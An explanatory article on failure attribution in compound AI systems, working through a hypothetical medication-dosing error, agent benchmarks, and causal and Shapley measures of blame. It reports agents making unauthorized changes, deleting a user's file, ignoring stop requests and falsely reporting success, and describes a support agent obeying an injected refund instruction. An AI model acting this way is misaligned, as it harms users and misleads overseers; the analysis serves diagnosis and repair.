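# Attributing a Harmful Outcome to a Stage of an AI System

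## What it means to blame one stage of an AI system

Failure attribution is the task of finding which part of an AI system caused a failed or harmful result. Developers increasingly build AI products from several models, tools and checks that pass results to one another, so a mistake in one part can show up in another. When people say that the planner or the safety check "was to blame", they may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

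### Composite systems, stages and traces

The usual technical term for such a product is "compound AI system". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search component that retrieves documents, or external tools. Their colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of business applications of language models looked up documents before answering, and that 30% chained several steps together. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) also uses the term for multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together.

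An AI system also includes people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, for defining a system as models plus technical components such as interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out users, operators and work instructions, although unsafe behaviour can arise from the interaction between a person and the interface. The term "composite AI system" means any set of models, tools, checkers and people that pass results along.

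The parts of a composite system do four kinds of work, called stages. Interpretation turns a request or a scene into a description of what someone wants or what is there. Planning chooses what to do, and execution does it. Checking compares another part's output with a standard and may halt the process.

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools. A simple example is a customer-support agent that reads a customer's message, decides whether the order qualifies for a refund, and calls the payment tool. A rule that stops refunds above a certain sum would be a check. In a self-driving car, perception software turns camera and radar signals into a list of nearby objects, a planner picks a path among them, a controller converts the path into steering and braking, and an emergency brake can override all of it. Real self-driving systems have more components. Baidu's Apollo,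 for example, combines 18 machine-learned models, according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021). In many software agents, by contrast, a single language model interprets, plans and acts, so the stages are categories for its outputs, not separate pieces of software.

A run is one execution of the system, from request to outcome. The record of a run is its trace, which many researchers call a trajectory. For software agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four things that each recorded step contains: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took (such as a tool call or a code edit), and what the environment returned. An agent that repairs a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and the trace of a lengthy task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, the word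 fragments that language models process. For a car, the equivalent record would hold the sensor data, the objects the software identified, the paths it planned, and the commands it sent to the wheels and brakes.

The trace is the main evidence for attribution, but it records only what happened, not what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. Running the system again does not reliably show this, because language models' outputs are partly random and the second run may differ for reasons unrelated to the suspected mistake.

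### A medication error

An imaginary hospital assistant has three stages. An interpreter reads the prescription, a planner works out how to fill it, and an executor looks up records and issues the order. Before the order goes out, a dose check multiplies the dose limit per kilogram by the patient's weight and blocks any dose above the result. The planner supplies the limit and the executor supplies the weight, so the check works only when both are right.

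The prescription is for 0.5 mg, but the interpreter reads it as 5 mg. The planner supplies the wrong limit, and the executor fetches another patient's weight. Either of these last two errors alone would have disabled the check. The tenfold dose passes the check, the executor issues the order, and the patient is harmed.

### Cause, fault, responsibility and liability

The simplest test of whether a stage *caused* the harm is whether its error was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it. The interpreter's misreading passes this test, because with 0.5 mg on the order there would have been no overdose. The planner's limit fails it, because the wrong weight would have let the dose through anyway, and the executor's error fails it for the same reason. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the two errors that disabled the check had no part in the harm. Causal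 theories differ in how they repair the test, but under any of these repairs a run can have several causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts something as causally responsible if it was *a* cause of the event, even if it was not the only or the most important one.

A stage is at *fault* when its output is wrong given the input it received. Kästner, Kang and Apel give the example of tax software in which one component calculates income, another uses that income to calculate deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions component worked correctly and the income component is at fault. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) turns much the same idea into a procedure for multi-agent systems. For each suspicious step, the method looks for earlier steps that account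 for the error. If it finds none, the step produced a wrong output from valid inputs and is the root cause. Otherwise, the error came from an earlier step.

By this standard, three stages in the medication case are to blame and the check is not. The first of the three misread a prescription it could have read correctly. That misreading doesn't excuse the planner's error, because the permitted dose per kilogram does not depend on the dose ordered. No earlier error explains why the executor opened the wrong patient's record. The check multiplied and compared as its designers intended.

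Blaming one part of a system requires a standard of correctness for that part, and machine-learned parts often lack one. Kästner and colleagues describe an image-captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The object detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had built an awkward sentence around the word, and the ranking model had picked that sentence out of 500. The language model received a bad input and also handled it badly, so the case does not fit a rule that places the error either in that model or upstream. Unlike a tax calculation, captioning has no specification that settles how good a sentence the model should have produced from those words.

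*Responsibility* concerns who should answer for the outcome, and establishing it requires norms as well as causes. Porter, Ryan and their co-authors, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, separate four senses of responsibility: causing an event, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A software stage can be a cause and have a task, but on their account it cannot have moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and such systems cannot choose to act differently. Finding that the planner supplied a wrong limit may therefore end the technical inquiry, but investigators would still need to establish who chose the source of the dose limits, who tested the assistant, if anyone did, and who decided whether a pharmacist had to review its orders.

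Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they were a cause of the outcome, could have acted differently and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A trace of the run provides evidence about causation but almost no evidence about the other conditions.

*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and each legal system sets its own conditions. Causing harm is not enough to make someone liable, and a personal contribution is not always necessary. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as an employer may be for an employee's wrong. Product liability does not require carelessness either. The European Union's *Directive (EU)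 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built into the product, so an injured patient could in principle win without establishing which stage of the assistant went wrong.

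### Failed tasks and harmful outcomes

A run fails when the system does not do what the user asked, and it is harmful when it damages someone or something. Both were true of the medication assistant, but often only one is. For example, a support agent that cannot find an order and gives up has failed without hurting anyone.

The opposite combination is easier to overlook. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it "harmful success" and illustrates it with a small programming job. The user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, and that can run repeatedly without adding the same material twice. The agent merges the files correctly, then empties the source file so that its contents can't be added again. The script passes the test for the task, but the user has lost the contents of a file that nobody asked the agent to change.

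The leading agents that Chen and colleagues tested completed 95% of the tasks in their benchmark, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. A test of task success can therefore miss a large amount of harm. The figures don't show how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because the researchers built the benchmark by searching for small changes of wording that led weaker agents to do damage, and kept the 150 best cases out of 1,046.

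*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to ordinary office work, although its tasks also contain deliberate traps. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, for a total of 2,211 runs. A fixed program scored separately whether each run reached the user's goal and whether the agent made any change the user had not authorized. The published rates give all four combinations of these two scores.

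| | No unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 77.8% | 11.4% |
| Goal not reached | 7.0% | 3.8% |

An unauthorized change breaches permission but may do no damage, so the right-hand column overstates harm in the ordinary sense. The upper row also needs correcting, because the scoring program counted every run of 45 ambiguous tasks as reaching the goal. The proper response to those tasks was to ask for clarification, so there was no goal to check. Among the remaining tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal included an unauthorized change. About two-thirds of the runs that missed the goal still stayed within the user's permissions.

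The distinction affects what an investigator looks for. Researchers on multi-agent failures commonly search for the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The script that emptied the file never failed, so by that definition it has no decisive step. An investigator would instead have to look for the step whose correction would have saved the file. Most evaluations of attribution methods use failed tasks, and how well their results apply to harm is partly a guess.

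Harm can also occur when no component is faulty, so there may be no faulty stage to find. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that reliability and safety are separate properties, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* applies this point to AI. A highly accurate face-recognition system can be used to persecute people, and its accuracy makes the persecution more effective. Conversely, airlines fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

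### Why the last action is a poor guess

The last step a system took before the damage is the easiest to find in a trace, and often the only one the victim saw. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example of how focusing on that step can be misleading. A customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The confirmation comes last and is harmless. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

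Liao and colleagues describe a general pattern in which later steps carry an early error forward until the failure becomes visible in a wrong answer or a run that stops short. Huo and colleagues give the case of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step and shows no sign of trouble until it is stuck in an endless loop. But blaming the earliest suspicious step is not necessarily more reliable than blaming the step where the failure appears. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing such errors, a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Annotators placed the decisive error at step 16.

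In the medication case, the last visible action is the executor's order for 5 mg. Issuing that order was correct, given the instruction the executor had received and a check that had flagged no problem. The executor made its mistake earlier, when it fetched the wrong weight, so an investigator who blamed it for the order would have named the right stage for the wrong reason.

Blaming the right stage matters because developers repair the stage they blame. If they blame the refund call, they may put tighter limits on the refund tool, which obstructs honest customers and leaves the agent just as likely to follow the next instruction hidden in a message. If they blame the decision, they will work on how the agent treats text from strangers. In the case of the medication assistant, a better interpreter would have prevented this patient's overdose, but the dose check would still fail to catch the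 next misreading. For the check to work, the hospital has to correct both the planner's limit and the executor's record lookup, because correcting only one would let the same overdose through again.

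## Telling misunderstanding, bad planning and faulty execution apart

Psychologists who study human error distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. One example is a driver who means to go to the fish store but follows the familiar route home and arrives without any fish. A mistake is an intended action that turns out to be wrong. Norman called mistakes "errors of intention", according to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020).

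The psychologist James Reason added lapses, which are failures of memory. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by whether the person meant to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved the desired result. A physician who writes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg makes a slip, and a nurse who forgets a dose until it is late has a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose makes a mistake, because the doctor follows a plan that is wrong.

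An episode can contain both kinds of error. In a 1990 definition quoted in the medical course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, Reason counted slips and lapses "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". He also considered mistakes much harder to detect. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he explained that it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been, so people may argue about a mistake even after noticing it. A slip is easier to recognize because the action can be compared with what the person intended.

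Neither Norman nor Reason has a separate category for misunderstanding. Norman set aside errors in choosing goals and making decisions, but he counted misjudging the situation as a slip. In one of his cases, someone types "edit" into a text editor without realizing that it is in command mode, and destroys the whole manuscript. Reason also counts it as a slip when a train driver sees a red signal as green. This may be good enough for a person, who perceives, plans and acts with one mind, but a composite AI system often has a separate part that interprets the request or the scene, and its developers need to know whether that part failed.

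### A test for each stage

Each test below checks whether something would still be wrong if the other stages had worked. In the examples, a customer has asked an AI support agent to refund one broken cup from a larger order.

| Stage | The stage is at fault if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | the system's account of the goal or the world is false | The agent records a request to refund the whole order |
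| Planning | the plan would fail even with a true account and exact execution | The agent plans to pay without checking for an earlier refund |
| Execution | the actions depart from a sound plan | The agent plans to refund $12 and enters $120 |

Refunding the whole order is a reasonable plan for the request the agent recorded, so the first example is a failure of interpretation only. But a false account does not always mean that interpretation failed, because the shop's database may have listed the wrong item.

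The planning test depends on what counts as failure. In the medication case, the planner set the wrong dose limit, but if the prescription had been read correctly, the order would have been harmless and the plan would have seemed to succeed. The planner is at fault only if a successful plan must also include a working dose check. Investigators therefore have to decide which safety requirements a plan must meet before they can apply the test.

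Execution is best judged part by part. The same plan was flawed as a whole, but it correctly required this patient's weight, so fetching another patient's weight was an execution fault.

Some causes of failure lie outside all three stages. A person may give a bad instruction, such as asking for a refund on the wrong order. Information can also be lost between stages. Suppose the interpreter records that the money should go to the person who bought the cup as a gift, but the form it passes to the planner has no field for that. The refund may then go to the wrong person even though each stage did its job correctly.

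The environment can change between when the system looks and when it acts, for instance if a human colleague issues the refund. A check that would have caught the problem also may not exist. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) gave defences and safeguards a key position in what Reason called the system approach to accidents. A later review, *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), urged researchers to move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

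### How researchers sort failed tasks

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to separate the stages, tested each one in isolation. It gave 18 language models four tasks in simulated homes: turning an instruction into a formal goal, dividing the goal into subgoals, choosing a sequence of actions, and predicting what each action requires and changes. While a model did one task, existing data or software handled the others, so an error in one could not affect the next.

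The models sometimes misinterpreted tasks. For "drinking water", for example, they might list an open freezer as part of the final goal, although opening it was at most an intermediate step. They also planned badly. The researchers put the rate of errors that made a plan infeasible at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps. Typically, the plan had the agent fetch something from a closed container without opening it. These results measure how well a model does each job when given good inputs. They don't identify the faulty stage in a particular run, where each stage works from the previous stage's output.

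Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Do the Chores*, examined failures of a complete agent. Their simulated household tasks contain nine goals on average and take a person more than 500 steps. In their agent, one planner divides the task into goals and a lower-level planner turns each goal into instructions. An executor carries these out with a library of movement and handling skills, a memory stores where objects are, and a critic checks for errors. The best version, running on GPT-5, met 59% of the conditions on the tasks' final checklists but completed only 16% of the tasks.

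The researchers then used a language model to classify 301 failed checklist items from the execution logs. It attributed 46.3% to execution errors, such as failing to reach a position or handling an object wrongly, 27.7% to planning and 26.0% to memory. The memory errors belong mostly under interpretation, because they include objects that the agent never found or remembered in the wrong place. Misreading the instruction had no category of its own and would probably have counted as planning. The percentages depend on how accurately the language model interpreted the logs.

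Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about the error counts. They started with a version that ran entirely on a small model and gave one module at a time a larger model. Upgrading the executor raised the share of conditions met from 24.5% to 27.1%, whereas upgrading the lower-level planner raised it to 42.8%. Execution had the most recorded errors, yet improving the planner helped far more. The figures are compatible with two explanations. The planner may have been issuing instructions that the executor could not carry out, with the labelling model attributing the failures to the executor. Or a larger language model may be little help to an executor limited by its fixed library of skills.

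In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a household agent whose stages are easier to inspect. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, explores the rooms and lists facts such as "the apple is inside the fridge". A planner then works from this list without seeing any images, and formal rules stop it from choosing actions whose preconditions aren't met.

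The researchers attribute each failed run to the earliest boundary that prevents completion. If the list of objects found during exploration omits one that the task requires, they attribute the failure to exploration. If the list is adequate and the agent still misses the goal, they attribute it to the search for a plan. Averaged over three model sizes, 2.3% of tasks in the first simulator and 4.5% in the second failed because of an inadequate list, usually because the vision-language model had missed something small, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1.0% of tasks, all in the second simulator, failed despite an adequate list.

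This rule has an advantage over blaming the earliest error because it excludes errors the agent recovered from. But it identifies only one boundary per run, so in the medication case it would select the misread prescription and leave out the two errors that disabled the dose check.

### Separate labels for harm

The amount of harm a failure causes is a poor guide to the kind of error behind it. In his chapter, Reason criticises managers, journalists and lawyers for assuming that a fatal accident must have begun with an enormous blunder. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is a slip that causes mild embarrassment, while an operator's slip with the controls at Chernobyl was a necessary part of the chain of events that led to the disaster.

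*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a monitoring system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that gives an unsafe trace three separate labels. The risk source is where the danger came from, the failure mode is what the agent did wrong, and the real-world harm is the damage that resulted. For the support agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in a customer's message, the risk source is the hidden instruction, the failure mode is paying out without proper approval, and the harm is financial.

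Earlier lists often treated prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads, as an alternative to unauthorized access. *AgentDoG* objects that prompt injection is an origin of risk and can lead to unauthorized access, so the two should not be alternatives under one label. The distinction is still hard to apply consistently, as the paper itself classes unauthorized access as a harm in its introduction but as a way of behaving in its section on the categories.

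*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the three labels to 1,000 synthetic traces, 497 of them unsafe. Annotators choose one of 8 risk sources (the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe), one of 14 failure modes (the dominant unsafe behaviour) and one of 10 harms (the main consequence). When several labels seem plausible, they pick the one most central to the chain of events. Choosing a single label of each type makes traces easy to count and compare, but it can hide a second valid cause.

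The failure modes also do not match the three stages. "Flawed planning or reasoning" includes misreading the user's intent, choosing an illogical sequence of actions and failing to foresee bad consequences. A developer who sees this label cannot tell whether to improve the system's understanding of requests or its planning.

People found the failure mode the hardest label to assign. Three independent annotators labelled a sample of 50 unsafe traces and matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source, 84.7% for the harm and 67.3% for the failure mode. GPT-5.4 correctly judged 73.7% of all traces as safe or unsafe, but it named the right failure mode for only 13.5% of the unsafe ones. The similarity between categories explains part of that low score, though the human annotators did much better with the same categories.

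*AgentDoG2* (2026), from November, keeps the three labels and expands the lists to 18 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. The additions cover problems that arise in long tasks, such as an agent never revoking temporary access it granted. Such an omission leaves no faulty action in the trace. According to Reason's chapter, an omission can begin when someone forms the plan, stores the intention, carries out the actions or checks the progress, so the missing step alone does not show which stage failed.

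Other additions include ignoring requests to stop and falsely reporting that a failed action succeeded. An agent may understand a request to stop, decide to continue and carry out that decision without error. Its plan fails by the user's standard, so it would count as bad planning under the planning test. But "bad planning" suggests a lack of skill, and the agent may have planned competently for a goal that nobody gave it.

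### Several causes for one failure

A test with a real car shows how easily misunderstanding, bad planning and faulty execution can be confused. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot. A model could request camera images, set the steering and speed for a limited time, or stop the car. The car kept moving on the last command while the model worked out the next one, and a person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts. Of the eleven attempts made, only GPT-6 Astra's second finished the course.

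In eight of the eleven attempts, the models misread the cone boundary. They saw the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. In the two other failures, the models got much further, and Ramabadran and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to planning. GPT-6 Astra sped up too early and left too little room for a turn, and Claude Fable 5.1 turned too gently. Delays and the limits of the steering also contributed. The researchers state that a single failure can have several causes. For example, they count Grok 4.6's second attempt among the eight misreadings, but in a closer analysis they give delay as the main cause and the car's width as another.

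The three tests can classify Claude Fable 5.1's third attempt in two ways, depending on what the model's account of the world includes. The model correctly noted that the lane bent to the right and ordered a "gentle 30% right" turn. The car turned too widely at that setting, and the driver braked as it headed for a traffic island. If the account covers only the lane, it was true and the plan was bad. If it also covers how sharply the car turns, the account was false, and the plan would have worked if the account had been true. The 2024 household benchmark avoided this ambiguity by separately testing predictions about the effects of actions.

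Causes outside the three stages may also have contributed. The researchers' prompt gave about 60 seconds as the time for a 90-degree turn at full steering and one metre per second, but the turning radius they measured during the trials implies about 25 seconds. After its second attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the car had turned far more than expected and decided to use 30% steering by default. The misleading example may therefore have led the model to steer too much on one attempt and then overcorrect by steering too little on the next. The model also sent its final steering command 20 seconds after its last camera image.

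### When one network does everything

In DrivingBench, a single model receives the images and issues the commands, so the stages are visible only in what it writes. AI companies release at most short summaries of these models' reasoning, so Ramabadran and colleagues required the model to give a brief written reason with every command. They report that this made the failures much easier to categorize.

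Sometimes other evidence supports the reason a model writes for its action. On its second attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the car was centred between green cones on the left and red cones on the right, then drove straight over the line. The colours did not mark the sides of the lane. This mistake is consistent with both the course layout and the car's path, so misreading the boundary is a convincing explanation.

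The same model's third attempt is harder to classify. The model first wrote, correctly, that it would ignore the colours and treat the line of cones as the left boundary. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the same place. Judged by what it wrote, this was an execution fault, because the model now understood the course but its commands departed from a sound plan. Ramabadran and colleagues nonetheless count it as another misreading of the boundary. They may be right, since the model could have described the boundary correctly without using that understanding to steer. The car also reached 2.8 metres per second when the model had requested 1, so the machinery did not follow the command exactly either.

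For a single network, an investigator can compare the network's written account of the scene with the actual scene, ask whether the written plan would have worked, and check whether the commands followed the plan. A mismatch shows where in the record the error appears, but it does not establish that the network formed the account first and derived the plan from it, or that the written reason includes everything that influenced the command.

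Failures are even harder to attribute to a stage when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Albinhassan and colleagues compared their household agent with models that choose each action directly from the current image, and they could sort those models' failures only by how the runs ended. In the harder simulator, the largest Qwen model of this kind failed 14.9% of all tasks because it kept requesting actions the simulator could not carry out. It ran out of steps on 44.8% and stopped too early on 13.4%. A model that ran out of steps may have overlooked an object or planned poorly, and the run ends the same way in both cases.

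If the stages are separate modules, developers can repair or replace the one at fault. A single network has no separate planner to replace, so a finding of bad planning can at most suggest different training, better information or an additional check. Developers can also divide the work between two parts, as Albinhassan and colleagues did. The same Qwen model solved 95.5% of the harder simulator's tasks with this design, compared with 26.9% when it acted directly, though much of that gain came from combining formal rules with a search over possible plans. For attribution, the main benefit is that the planner receives information about the scene only through the list of facts. If the list omits the fork, the planner has no information about it, whereas a sentence in a single network's reasoning may have had no effect on what the network did.

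## Causal tests and ways of dividing blame

A stage can be at fault without causing the harm, and several faulty stages can jointly cause it. Researchers in causality have proposed tests of which faults were causes, and game theorists have proposed rules for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. These tests and rules give different answers in the medication case, in which an interpreter misread 0.5 mg as 5 mg, a planner supplied the wrong dose limit, and an executor fetched the wrong patient's weight.

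Let I, P and E stand for the faults of the interpreter, the planner and the executor. Each is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if the stage worked correctly. The patient gets an overdose if the interpreter misreads the prescription and at least one of the other two faults disables the dose check:

harm = I and (P or E)

In the actual run, all three are 1.

### Two faults that each disable the check

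Under the but-for test, which changes one fault at a time, only the misreading counts as a cause. The wrong limit and the wrong weight were each enough to disable the check, so neither was necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If five independent errors had each been enough to disable the check, none would count as a cause by this test.

This problem also arises in law, where the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The misreading and the wrong limit were together sufficient for the overdose, and the limit was a necessary part of that pair. The same is true of the misreading and the wrong weight, so all three faults pass the test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares Wright's test with a more formal definition developed by the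 computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

Halpern and Pearl's definition uses a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, an investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it, keeping background conditions as they were.

The original definition, from 2001, repairs the but-for test by allowing contingencies, which are changes to other variables. To test the planner's fault, the investigator first sets E to 0, as if the executor had fetched the right weight. Harm now depends on the planner, so the wrong limit is a cause, and the same reasoning makes the wrong weight a cause. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the definition also requires that, under the contingency, the fault still leads to harm even if the investigator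 resets any of the intermediate variables to their actual values.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricted the contingencies so that an investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. The executor fetched the wrong weight, so E has to stay at 1 while the investigator tests P, and changing P alone does not prevent the harm. Changing P and E together prevents it, so under the modified definition the two faults together are one cause, and each is only part of a cause. The misreading is a cause by itself.

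This distinction is useful to a developer. If the check had failed only when both the limit and the weight were wrong, correcting either one would have saved the patient, and each fault would be a full cause under the modified definition. The original definition gives the same answer in both situations. However, Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one.

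### A fault that never comes into play

In a variant of the case, the planner leaves the dose check out of the plan. The executor's lookup software still has a bug that would return the wrong patient's weight, but nothing requests a weight. It seems obvious that the omission contributed to the overdose and the bug did not.

The but-for test fails to identify the planner's omission of the check as a cause, because even if the planner had included it, the bug would have supplied the wrong weight and the overdose would still have gone through. Philosophers call this preemption, because one potential cause acts before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

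Halpern's solution is to add variables for what happened along the way. Let S mean that the system skipped the check, and B mean that the check ran with the wrong weight:

S = P

B = E and not S

harm = I and (S or B)

In the actual run, S is 1 and B is 0. If the investigator holds B at 0 and sets P to 0, the harm disappears, so the omission is a cause. No comparable test shows that the bug is a cause, because with the check skipped, the overdose goes through whatever the lookup would have returned. Under the original definition, the further condition gives the same result.

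| Test | Wrong limit (planner) | Wrong weight (executor) | Omitted check (planner) | Unused bug (executor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Without S and B, the equations for the variant reduce to the formula for the original case, so any definition gives the same result for both. An investigator therefore needs a trace that records whether the check ran and which weight it used.

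The choice of variables can also change the verdict even when the facts are the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire for which lightning and a dropped match were each sufficient, and the argument also applies to the original medication case. Suppose the investigator adds one variable for "the wrong weight alone disabled the check". Its value was 0 because the limit was also wrong. Holding it at 0 makes the planner's fault a full cause, and the executor's fault no longer counts as a cause at all. A variable for the wrong limit alone would have the opposite effect, and variables for every route would make each fault a full cause.

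Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables express which details of the mechanism the investigator cares about. But if different companies supplied the planner and the executor, each would have a reason to propose a causal model that clears its own product. If a model describes one supplier's fault in more detail than the other's, that difference needs a justification that does not depend on the verdict.

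### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All of these tests give yes-or-no answers, or at most distinguish a cause from part of one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility. A fault's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that fault. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

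The misreading makes a difference without any other change, so its responsibility is 1. The wrong limit would make a difference only if the weight were right. That is one change, so the planner's responsibility is 1/2, and the executor's is 1/2 for the same reason. A third independent error in the check would reduce each share to 1/3. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each person who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that person's vote mattered. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

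They also suggest using the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults. When every stage of the medication assistant works properly, each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the patient's safety, because one other stage has to fail before the outcome depends on it. The patient therefore stays safe if any single stage fails. If a stage had a responsibility of 1 for the safe outcome, one error at that stage could cause an overdose.

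Some evidence suggests that the measure resembles ordinary judgement. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This supports the measure as a description of how people judge, but does not show that they judge well.

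The measure ignores some differences that people care about. It assigns a responsibility of 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, although the 100 may reasonably feel that they share responsibility. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Their degree of blame also depends on what the person believed before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. For example, if ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. But if each marksman thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

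In a composite AI system, the measure applies most naturally to the people who built or ran it. Suppose an engineer loads a faulty table of dose limits into the planner, and that the interpreter misreads 1% of prescriptions and the executor independently fetches the wrong weight 10% of the time. The engineer's blame depends on whose beliefs, and from what time, enter the calculation:

- If the engineer was certain that the table was correct, the degree of blame is 0.
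- If the engineer should have discovered the error, the calculation uses the beliefs of someone who had. Harm then requires a misreading. The table's responsibility is 1 when the weight is right and 1/2 when it is wrong, which averages 0.95. Multiplied by the 1% chance of a misreading, this gives 0.0095 for each prescription.
- After an overdose, the misreading is certain, and the figure rises to 0.95.

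Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated all three states of belief as relevant. The formula can make a dispute about negligence more precise, but someone still has to decide what the engineer ought to have known.

### Dividing a fixed total

The degrees of responsibility in the medication case are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. They add up to 2 rather than 1 because each one separately measures how close one fault came to deciding the outcome alone. Two faults that were both necessary would each get 1. The numbers are not shares, so a hospital could not use them directly to split a repair bill.

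The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides blame into shares. It is calculated by adding the faults one at a time, assigning the harm to whichever fault brings it about, and averaging the results over every possible order (six orders for three faults). Correcting the faults one at a time and assigning the harm to the fault whose correction prevents it gives the same shares.

| Order | Fault that brings about the harm | Correction that prevents the harm |
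|---|---|---|
| I, P, E | P | I |
| I, E, P | E | I |
| P, I, E | I | I |
| P, E, I | I | E |
| E, I, P | I | I |
| E, P, I | I | P |

The interpreter appears four times in each column, and the planner and executor once each. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, respectively. For larger systems, a formula replaces the list. It calculates how much a stage adds to every possible group of the other stages and weights each result by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n is the total number of stages and s is the size of the group.

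The but-for test identifies which single correction would have prevented this overdose. The degree of responsibility measures how far each fault was from passing that test, and the Shapley value divides one unit of harm among the faults. None of the three ranks future repairs. The planner and executor together receive a third of the Shapley total, but the hospital has no working check unless both are corrected.

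The Shapley value also ignores how the harm came about, because it depends only on which combinations of faults produce harm. Those combinations are the same whether the wrong weight helped to disable the check or the system skipped the check. The executor's unused bug therefore gets 1/6 of the blame, although it had no part in the overdose. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the bug 0, provided the causal model includes the intermediate events.

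### Why no rule has every desirable property

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined what a fair rule should do when several agents make a series of decisions together. They divide the gap between the agents' actual average performance and the best performance they could have achieved. Four of the properties they consider are:

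- efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap;
- symmetry: agents whose corrections would help equally get equal blame;
- invariance: an agent whose correction never helps gets no blame;
- performance monotonicity: an agent does not get more blame for a change in its own behaviour that leaves the result as good or better, if the others behave as before.

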